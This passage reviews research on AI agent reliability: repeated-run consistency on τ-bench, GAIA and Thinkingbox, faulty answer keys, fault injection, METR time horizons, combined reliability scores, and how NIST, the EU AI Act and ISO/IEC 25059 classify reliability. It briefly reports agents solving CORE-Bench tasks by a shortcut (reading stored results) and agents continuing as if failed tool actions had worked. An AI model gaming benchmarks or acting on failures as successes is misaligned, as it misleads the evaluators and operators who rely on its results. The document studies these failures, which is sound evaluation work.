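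Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Agents usually chose similar types of action on each run but varied the order. On GAIA, the amount of computing they used also varied widely.

Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well. Rewording was a bigger problem, although the newest models did modestly better. This is odd, because rewording a request doesn't change the task, while a failed tool makes it harder.

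Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The τ-bench results are based on few tasks. If an agent always solves 80% of tasks of this kind and never solves the rest, its score on 26 of them will typically be off by about 8 percentage points because of which tasks the benchmark happens to include. Running each task more times doesn't reduce this error.

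### How faulty answer keys distort the scores

The original airline set had 50 tasks, but an earlier check had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 and compared the results with those for all 50.

Accuracy was much higher on the checked tasks. Predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent, and calibration improved the most. Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks with a confidence of 0.95, but its answers to 24 of them are marked wrong because the answer keys are faulty. Its measured accuracy is 52%, so it seems overconfident by 43 points. On the 26 tasks with sound keys, it is right every time and slightly underconfident.

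Consistency did not reliably improve. The agent in this example would get a perfect consistency score on either set, because a faulty answer key marks it wrong in every run. So a high consistency score is not evidence that the answer key is right.

Such errors can be hard to find until agents become good enough to expose them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents rerun the code behind scientific papers. They found that 15 tasks contained errors and that an agent could solve 20 by a shortcut, such as reading a result already stored in a file.

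### Results on newer models

The largest test of repeated runs on more recent models is Thinkingbox, from researchers at Microsoft and several universities. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 14 ready-made models, and several they had trained further, on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a database. A program then checks the database, and the agent fails if it missed a required change or made an extra one. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

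The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of a model's successful runs that came from tasks it solved all 20 times.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Successes on tasks it always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving each task, it would almost never solve one 20 times in a row. Its actual pass^20 was 47.5%, so it behaves much more like agent A than agent B. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its result varied between runs on more than three quarters of the tasks. An operator who tried each task once would have little idea which ones the model could solve reliably.

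Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between runs. Real customers vary too, but the scores don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the agent. GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.3%, lower than the older GPT-5.4's 65.4%, so a newer model isn't always better at this kind of work.

An agent's average score can stay stable between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 scenarios. The agent's average quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. However, it passed only 15 scenarios in all five runs and failed one in all five, with mixed results on the other 16.

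*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same effect when it repeated tasks from an existing benchmark. Scores changed between runs on 18% of tasks for the most consistent agent and on 46% for the least consistent. Tasks recorded as successes tended to score lower when repeated, and those recorded as failures tended to score higher, so the average barely changed. In a larger set of 87 tasks, 24 passed at least once, but only 12 passed all five times.

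Nadgir and colleagues applied four of the measures from Rabanser and colleagues to five agents, based on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using a corrected version of CORE-Bench. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, but predictability was poor. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and none was better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Agents reported lower confidence after more tool errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether they eventually succeeded. The improvement in calibration on GAIA and τ-bench therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

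### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. It lets testers study problems that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Netflix popularised a version called chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a live service. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) was an early attempt to apply fault injection to agents, alongside tests of consistency and robustness.

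The high scores for handling faults that Rabanser and colleagues reported are hard to reconcile with the results in Thinkingbox. On average, 80% of the failed runs in Thinkingbox involved an agent that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Some agents continued as if the action had worked. The results may differ because retrying often solves a temporary outage, while an agent that looked up the wrong booking has to notice its own mistake.

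How well agents cope with a faulty tool depends heavily on the type of fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools and changed the tools' replies. It tested five configurations, based on older models such as GPT-4.1 mini, with twelve types of fault. Averaging the published scores gives a pass rate of 92% when a tool failed to run properly but only 48% when it returned bad data. When a tool returns a plausible but incorrect price, for example, the agent gets no error message to alert it to the problem.

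AgentChaos (2026), a tool by Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues, changes the language model's replies instead of the tools' replies. It offers 65 fault settings, and its developers tested it on five agent systems with four models. The faults lowered every system's pass@1, by up to about 50 percentage points. Empty or cut-off replies did more damage than the most severe faults, because later steps used them without any sign of trouble. Cut-off replies were also the hardest fault to diagnose, with 4.3% accuracy. The five systems ranked in the same order with all four models, which suggests that the software around a model has a large effect on how well an agent copes with faults.

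Testers who inject faults choose how often the faults occur, so the resulting score doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. If each tool call fails with a probability of 0.2, an agent that makes ten calls has an 89% chance of meeting at least one fault, which few real services would tolerate. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tries to use a more realistic mixture of faults. MCP is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and the researchers matched their faults to incidents recorded in 1,774 public software projects. They also distinguished permanent, temporary and intermittent faults, and concluded that size alone doesn't make a model more tolerant of faults. An operator still needs records of how often its own tools fail, because matching the kinds of fault doesn't give their frequency.

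### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents need a separate test of reliability because they are far from perfect, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. They are answering the objection that a capable enough agent would need no such test. They accept this for a perfect agent, which is consistent because it always succeeds and can truthfully state complete confidence.

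The objection has some mathematical support even when accuracy is below 100%. An agent with an average success rate of 93% must have an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.93 − 1)², or 0.74, however its failures are distributed. This may partly explain why accuracy and consistency agree on CORE-Bench. But at lower accuracy the two can differ widely. In Thinkingbox, Opus 5 beat Kimi-K3 by 9 points on pass@1 and by 30 points on pass^20, a difference that could not have been predicted from accuracy alone.

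A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each measure differently or leave it out. This is reasonable for the measures of actions. Outcome consistency is harder to give up, because a brainstorming tool should produce useful ideas every time, even though the ideas should vary.

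The study also covered only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Rabanser and colleagues list both limitations and plan to test other benchmarks and scaffolds. Results from Nadgir and colleagues suggest that a different scaffold could change the findings considerably. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of their tasks with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% with another called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them with CORE-Agent but 82.1% with a third, OpenCode. A reliability score therefore describes a model and scaffold together, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' rule that evidence applies only to the configuration that engineers tested.

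Rabanser and colleagues also concede that testing agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they are in use, since an agent may need a higher temperature to be most accurate.

### Time horizons at different success rates

Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so another measure of an agent is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, written for the evaluation organisation METR. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and worked out how long people take on tasks where a model has a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the agent may finish them much sooner.

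METR fits a curve to each model's results. We can write it as

P(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. Suppose *h* is nine hours and *b* is 1.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour |
| 99% | About 5 minutes |

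An agent with a nine-hour horizon may thus be dependable only on very short tasks. The exact lengths depend on *b*, and a steeper curve would bring them closer together.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third in every run, failed a third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. If it would never fail the tasks it solved in every run, its pass^k at this length would level off at around one third as *k* grows, instead of falling to zero.

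Horizons have grown so quickly that they are hard to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was getting harder.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar pace to the 50% ones. This is weaker evidence of growing reliability than it seems. METR (2026) warned in January that the two figures are not fully independent, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. A change in results on very hard tasks can therefore shift the part of the curve that describes easy ones. In March, METR (2026) noted that its estimates then used only about 230 tasks, and that the choice of tasks alone could make a horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

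METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would depend heavily on the quality of those tasks. If the answer keys for 2% of the tasks marked correct work wrong, even a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

People don't succeed every time either, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than people, using METR's records of human attempts. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A comparison with people is often more useful to an employer than a fixed success rate. But when human and model success rates decline almost in parallel as tasks get longer, a small improvement in the model moves their crossing point a long way, so this horizon can grow very fast without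 a matching gain in reliability. METR's human testers also lacked the background knowledge that an experienced employee would have, so a model that outperforms them may still be less reliable than the person who normally does the job.

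## Combined reliability scores and official standards

Tests of an AI system can produce a dozen figures, such as accuracy, calibration error and pass^k, but a buyer choosing between two systems may want only one. A combined score provides it. Testers measure several properties, put the results on one scale, usually from 0 to 1, multiply each by a weight and add them up:

S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_k s_k

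Here s_j is the score for property *j*, w_j is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Rabanser and colleagues use this form for their overall agent score.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose a buyer compares two invented models on three properties.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to distribution shift | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 | 0.70 |
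| Combined score, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Combined score, weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

B scores higher with equal weights, and A scores higher when adversarial robustness gets only a tenth of the weight. If accuracy and robustness to shift share the rest equally, the ranking flips when adversarial robustness has a weight of one sixth. The right weights depend on the use, so they can't be determined from the measurements. The buyer of a spam filter might give adversarial robustness a third of the weight, while a factory that sorts screws with a camera no outsider can reach might give it none.

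Weighting the properties equally still gives the most influence to the one that varies most between models. Models A and B differ by 0.5 on adversarial robustness and by 0.1 on the other two, so adversarial robustness determines their ranking unless its weight is small.

A sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A model that scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three properties gets 0.67 with equal weights, slightly more than one that scores 0.65 on all three. If a zero on any property would make a system unusable, the buyer should set a minimum for each property, as Rabanser and colleagues want for safety, and compare combined scores only among the models that pass.

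In the estimates of λ from cells, the weights were frequencies of use, so the weighted sum was a probability of error. A combined score isn't a probability, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of uses will succeed.

### Five properties in one score

Corso and colleagues built the holistic reliability score, the most thoroughly tested combined score for image classifiers. In the table, *p* is a model's accuracy on new pictures from the same source as its training data.

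| Property | How to calculate the score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | *p* |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Average accuracy on three shifted datasets, divided by *p* |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack, divided by *p* |
| Calibration | 1 − (average ECE / 0.5), over the familiar and shifted datasets |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Average AUROC of four detection methods |

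The calibration score uses a divisor of 0.5, which is the ECE of a two-category classifier that is always completely confident and right half the time. The AUROC here measures how well a method separates familiar pictures from ones outside the model's task, such as random noise or satellite images shown to an animal classifier. The combined score is the average of the five scores, although Corso and colleagues write that the weights should depend on the application.

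Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of familiar pictures, on 72%, 64% and 76% of those in the three shifted datasets, and on 20% under attack. Its robustness to shift is 0.883 and its adversarial robustness is 0.25. Suppose also that its average ECE is 0.09, which gives a calibration score of 0.82, and that its detection score is 0.85. The combined score is then (0.80 + 0.883 + 0.25 + 0.82 + 0.85) / 5, or 0.721.

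Dividing by *p* can lower a model's combined score even when the model improves. Suppose developers raise accuracy on familiar pictures from 80% to 90% and change nothing else. The robustness scores fall to 0.785 and 0.222 because the same accuracies are now divided by a larger number, and the combined score drops from 0.721 to 0.715. Anyone who uses the score to choose a model should therefore also look at the raw accuracies.

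Corso and colleagues calculated the score for 521 models, of which they had trained 287 themselves. The models performed three tasks:

- identifying 182 species of animal in pictures from automatic cameras, with shifted data from cameras in other places
- classifying land use in satellite images into 62 kinds, with shifted data from later years
- finding cancer in the lymph-node slides of Camelyon17, with shifted data from other hospitals

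Each task also had a shifted dataset with mild artificial corruptions. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 3/255.

### How the properties relate

If the five properties rose and fell together, testers could measure one and skip the rest. To check this, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training approach and subtracted each group's average, so that differences between approaches would not create a correlation. For each pair of properties, they then calculated R², the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other explains.

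| Pair of properties | Animals | Satellite images | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to shift and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy and robustness to shift | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Robustness to shift and adversarial robustness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Of the 30 values for the ten pairs, 24 were below 0.2. Calibration and robustness to shift were the only pair with a clear positive relationship on all three tasks, which Corso and colleagues attribute mainly to the fine-tuned models. Accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative relationship.

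The low values for accuracy and robustness to shift partly result from the definitions. On the animal and satellite tasks, models that were more accurate on familiar pictures also tended to be more accurate on shifted ones. Dividing by *p* is meant to remove this effect, much as effective robustness does in the work of Taori and colleagues. The table therefore shows that ordinary accuracy hardly predicts what *proportion* of that accuracy survives a shift, not that it is useless for predicting accuracy elsewhere.

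### What raised several scores at once

Some techniques improved only one property. Temperature scaling usually improved calibration without changing the other properties. Adversarial training was the only approach that consistently made models much more resistant to attack, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on the animal task.

Three other approaches raised the average combined score across the three tasks. Ensembles of up to five models raised it by 0.12 and improved everything except the detection of unfamiliar inputs, though a fifth model added little. Data augmentation and fine-tuning each raised it by about 0.08. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures. In fine-tuning, developers take a network already trained on a large general dataset and train it further on their own task.

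These gains are for the best model in each group relative to the best ordinary model. A group with more models is more likely to include one that scores high by luck, so the figures may overstate the gain that a developer who trains one model should expect.

Fine-tuning helped less on the lymph-node slides, mostly because the fine-tuned models had low adversarial robustness. This weakness may matter little to a hospital that controls its own scanners. With equal weights, though, adversarial robustness would still make up a fifth of the score, which could lead the hospital to reject the model that performs best on slides from a new laboratory.

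In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues at Google had already shown in 2022 that large pretrained networks could do well on many tests of reliability together. They tested models on ten types of task and 40 datasets of pictures and text. They counted a model as reliable if it handled uncertainty well, generalised to new data and adapted quickly from a few examples. Corso and colleagues did not include adaptation among their five properties, so the two groups would not necessarily prefer the same model.

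### Better scores and better performance in use

The Stanford team behind the holistic score also wrote an article for policymakers, published by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work. They argue that if improving one measured property mostly leaves the others unchanged, it may also leave unmeasured properties unchanged, including performance in real use. A developer could then raise all five scores and still deliver a system that fails as often as before.

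This warning is reasonable, but the study didn't test it directly, since none of the models was in use. The shifted datasets come closest to real conditions, and several techniques did improve results on those. The article reports that data augmentation gave no clear improvement in calibration, whereas the paper found that the best models with augmentation improved most in calibration. The claim that nearly every technique helps only one property therefore seems too strong.

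The researchers conclude that regulators should decide which properties matter for each use and how to test them, rather than try to write one technical test for reliability. The team's own single score is somewhat at odds with this advice, though the paper describes the score as one tool among several and warns that averaging loses detail. A developer can use the score to find promising techniques, but a regulator who used it as a pass mark would approve some systems for strengths their users don't need.

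Corso and colleagues do not set a passing score. They point out that aviation may require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while doctors accept far higher failure rates when the alternative treatment is also risky. They propose that researchers build complete systems for realistic problems and use them to work out how reliable each component has to be.

### Models that pass the same tests but disagree

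Two models with the same scores may not be interchangeable. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two simple models to infer air temperature from other sensors. Both used humidity, but each also used chemical sensors that the other did not. The models had similar errors on the training data and on data from a later period. They were about equally well calibrated, and random noise in the inputs harmed them about equally. Yet the gap between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature.

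For example, suppose thermometer A reads one degree too high on cold days and one degree too low on hot days, and thermometer B does the reverse. Both are off by one degree on average. If a weather station replaces A with B, its cold days will seem two degrees colder and its hot days two degrees hotter, and someone studying the records could wrongly conclude that the climate had changed.

Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability. A training method has it if different models trained for the same purpose give matching readings of the same thing. Testing one model can't establish this, so she recommends training several versions and comparing their outputs. When two models do equally well on the standard tests, she would prefer the one whose readings agree more closely with those of other versions.

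The experiment is small and used linear formulas, not neural networks. It's also not surprising that models with different sensors make different errors. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because several models can make the same mistake. But like comparing a compressed classifier with the original, this check needs no new labels, so a team could run it on recorded inputs before replacing one version of a model with another.

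### How official documents divide the subject

Three official documents deal with the same properties under different headings.

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats being "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. As quoted by CSET, it defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", which is almost identical to the engineering definition. The same heading covers robustness, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

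NIST puts attacks mainly under another heading, "secure and resilient", which covers adversarial examples, tampering with training data and theft of models. That heading also includes some accidents, because NIST calls a system resilient if it can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment or use". An unusual snowfall could therefore count under either heading.

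Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can borrow money. A road-sign reader in a car comes mostly under separate vehicle rules. Article 15 requires systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". It doesn't use reliability as a heading. Robustness concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and cybersecurity includes protection against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

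The word "consistently" most naturally means that accuracy must not decline over the years. It's unclear whether it also covers a program that accepts a job applicant on one run and rejects the same person on the next.

**ISO and IEC.** ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard from these two international standards bodies, adapts a general model of software quality to AI. It places robustness within reliability, alongside older software properties such as availability and fault tolerance. A robust system keeps giving correct results "under any circumstances", including when inputs are adversarial, unfamiliar or invalid. The standard therefore treats resistance to attack as partly a matter of reliability, whereas NIST and the EU mostly place it under security.

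The table gives the most natural heading for some common failures. The classification is approximate, because the documents don't list failures one by one.

| Failure | NIST framework | AI Act | ISO/IEC 25059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an ordinary request | Valid and reliable | Accuracy | Functional correctness |
| More errors in fog | Valid and reliable | Robustness | Reliability (robustness) |
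| A crash when a data feed stops | Valid and reliable, or resilient | Robustness | Reliability (fault tolerance) |
| An error caused by a vandal's sticker | Secure and resilient | Cybersecurity | Reliability (robustness) |
| More errors for one group of people | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Accuracy, and the rules on training data | Functional correctness, and reduction of social risks |

A company that reports on "robustness" should name the document it follows. Readers could expect that section to include results for attacks under the ISO/IEC definition, but under Article 15 they would look for those results in the section on cybersecurity. Article 15 has no separate heading for overconfidence.

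### What the documents require

None of the three sets a numerical threshold for reliability. Under NIST's framework, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed, but they decide what level of risk is acceptable. The framework is voluntary and non-binding, as the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. ISO/IEC 25059 names the qualities to consider but sets no minimum scores.

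The AI Act comes closest to requiring numbers. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds but must do so before testing, so it can't set them to fit the results.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. If only 30 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable, a program that rejects everyone is 97% accurate and would pass a 95% accuracy threshold. It would fail a second threshold for sensitivity, because it identifies none of the suitable applicants.

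European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, and regulators will presume that a provider who follows the official standards complies with the parts of the law they cover. These standards could specify how to measure robustness for particular uses, even if no single figure suits every use.

### Where the rules stand

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Those for listed uses such as hiring and lending were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in certain regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). Until the duties apply, no provider has to defend its idea of an "appropriate" level under Article 15.

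NIST is replacing its framework and released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on December 9, 2026 (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence", and that for now it covers the same technologies. In 2025, the government had instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but that change has little bearing on how anyone measures reliability.

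NIST still covers attacks in separate documents. On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI and defences against them, with a focus on agents. It is accepting comments until December 18.

### NIST's method for designing evaluations

The framework calls for testing but does not specify how to do it. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for doing so. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft on August 7 and took comments until October 6. The method is meant for all kinds of AI, from simple statistical models to agents.

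Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. For a bank that wants an agent to answer customers' questions, they might look like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The bank states what it needs to know, for example whether the agent gives wrong information about fees.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and builds the tests, perhaps from 500 real questions in their natural proportions.
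3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and records the results.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results support, and what they leave open, such as questions in other languages.

Like the SMART framework, the method organises an evaluation without supplying the tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST division chief Mark Przybocki says a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. ARIA, another NIST programme, uses three separate exercises to test the model, let people try to break it, and observe it in the field.

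Marks reports that the draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once people target it. Combined scores are vulnerable because a developer who wants a higher total will work on whichever property is easiest to improve. Temperature scaling, for example, raises the calibration score without correcting any wrong answers.

Custom evaluations have a drawback that Marks doesn't discuss. If two vendors each design their own tests, a buyer can't tell whether one vendor's 97% is better than the other's 94%. The buyer could ask both vendors to test their systems on the same sample of the buyer's requests, use the same definition of failure, and report each property separately. A small buyer may lack the staff or bargaining power to insist on this, and would be the most likely to fall back on a published score whose weights someone else chose.
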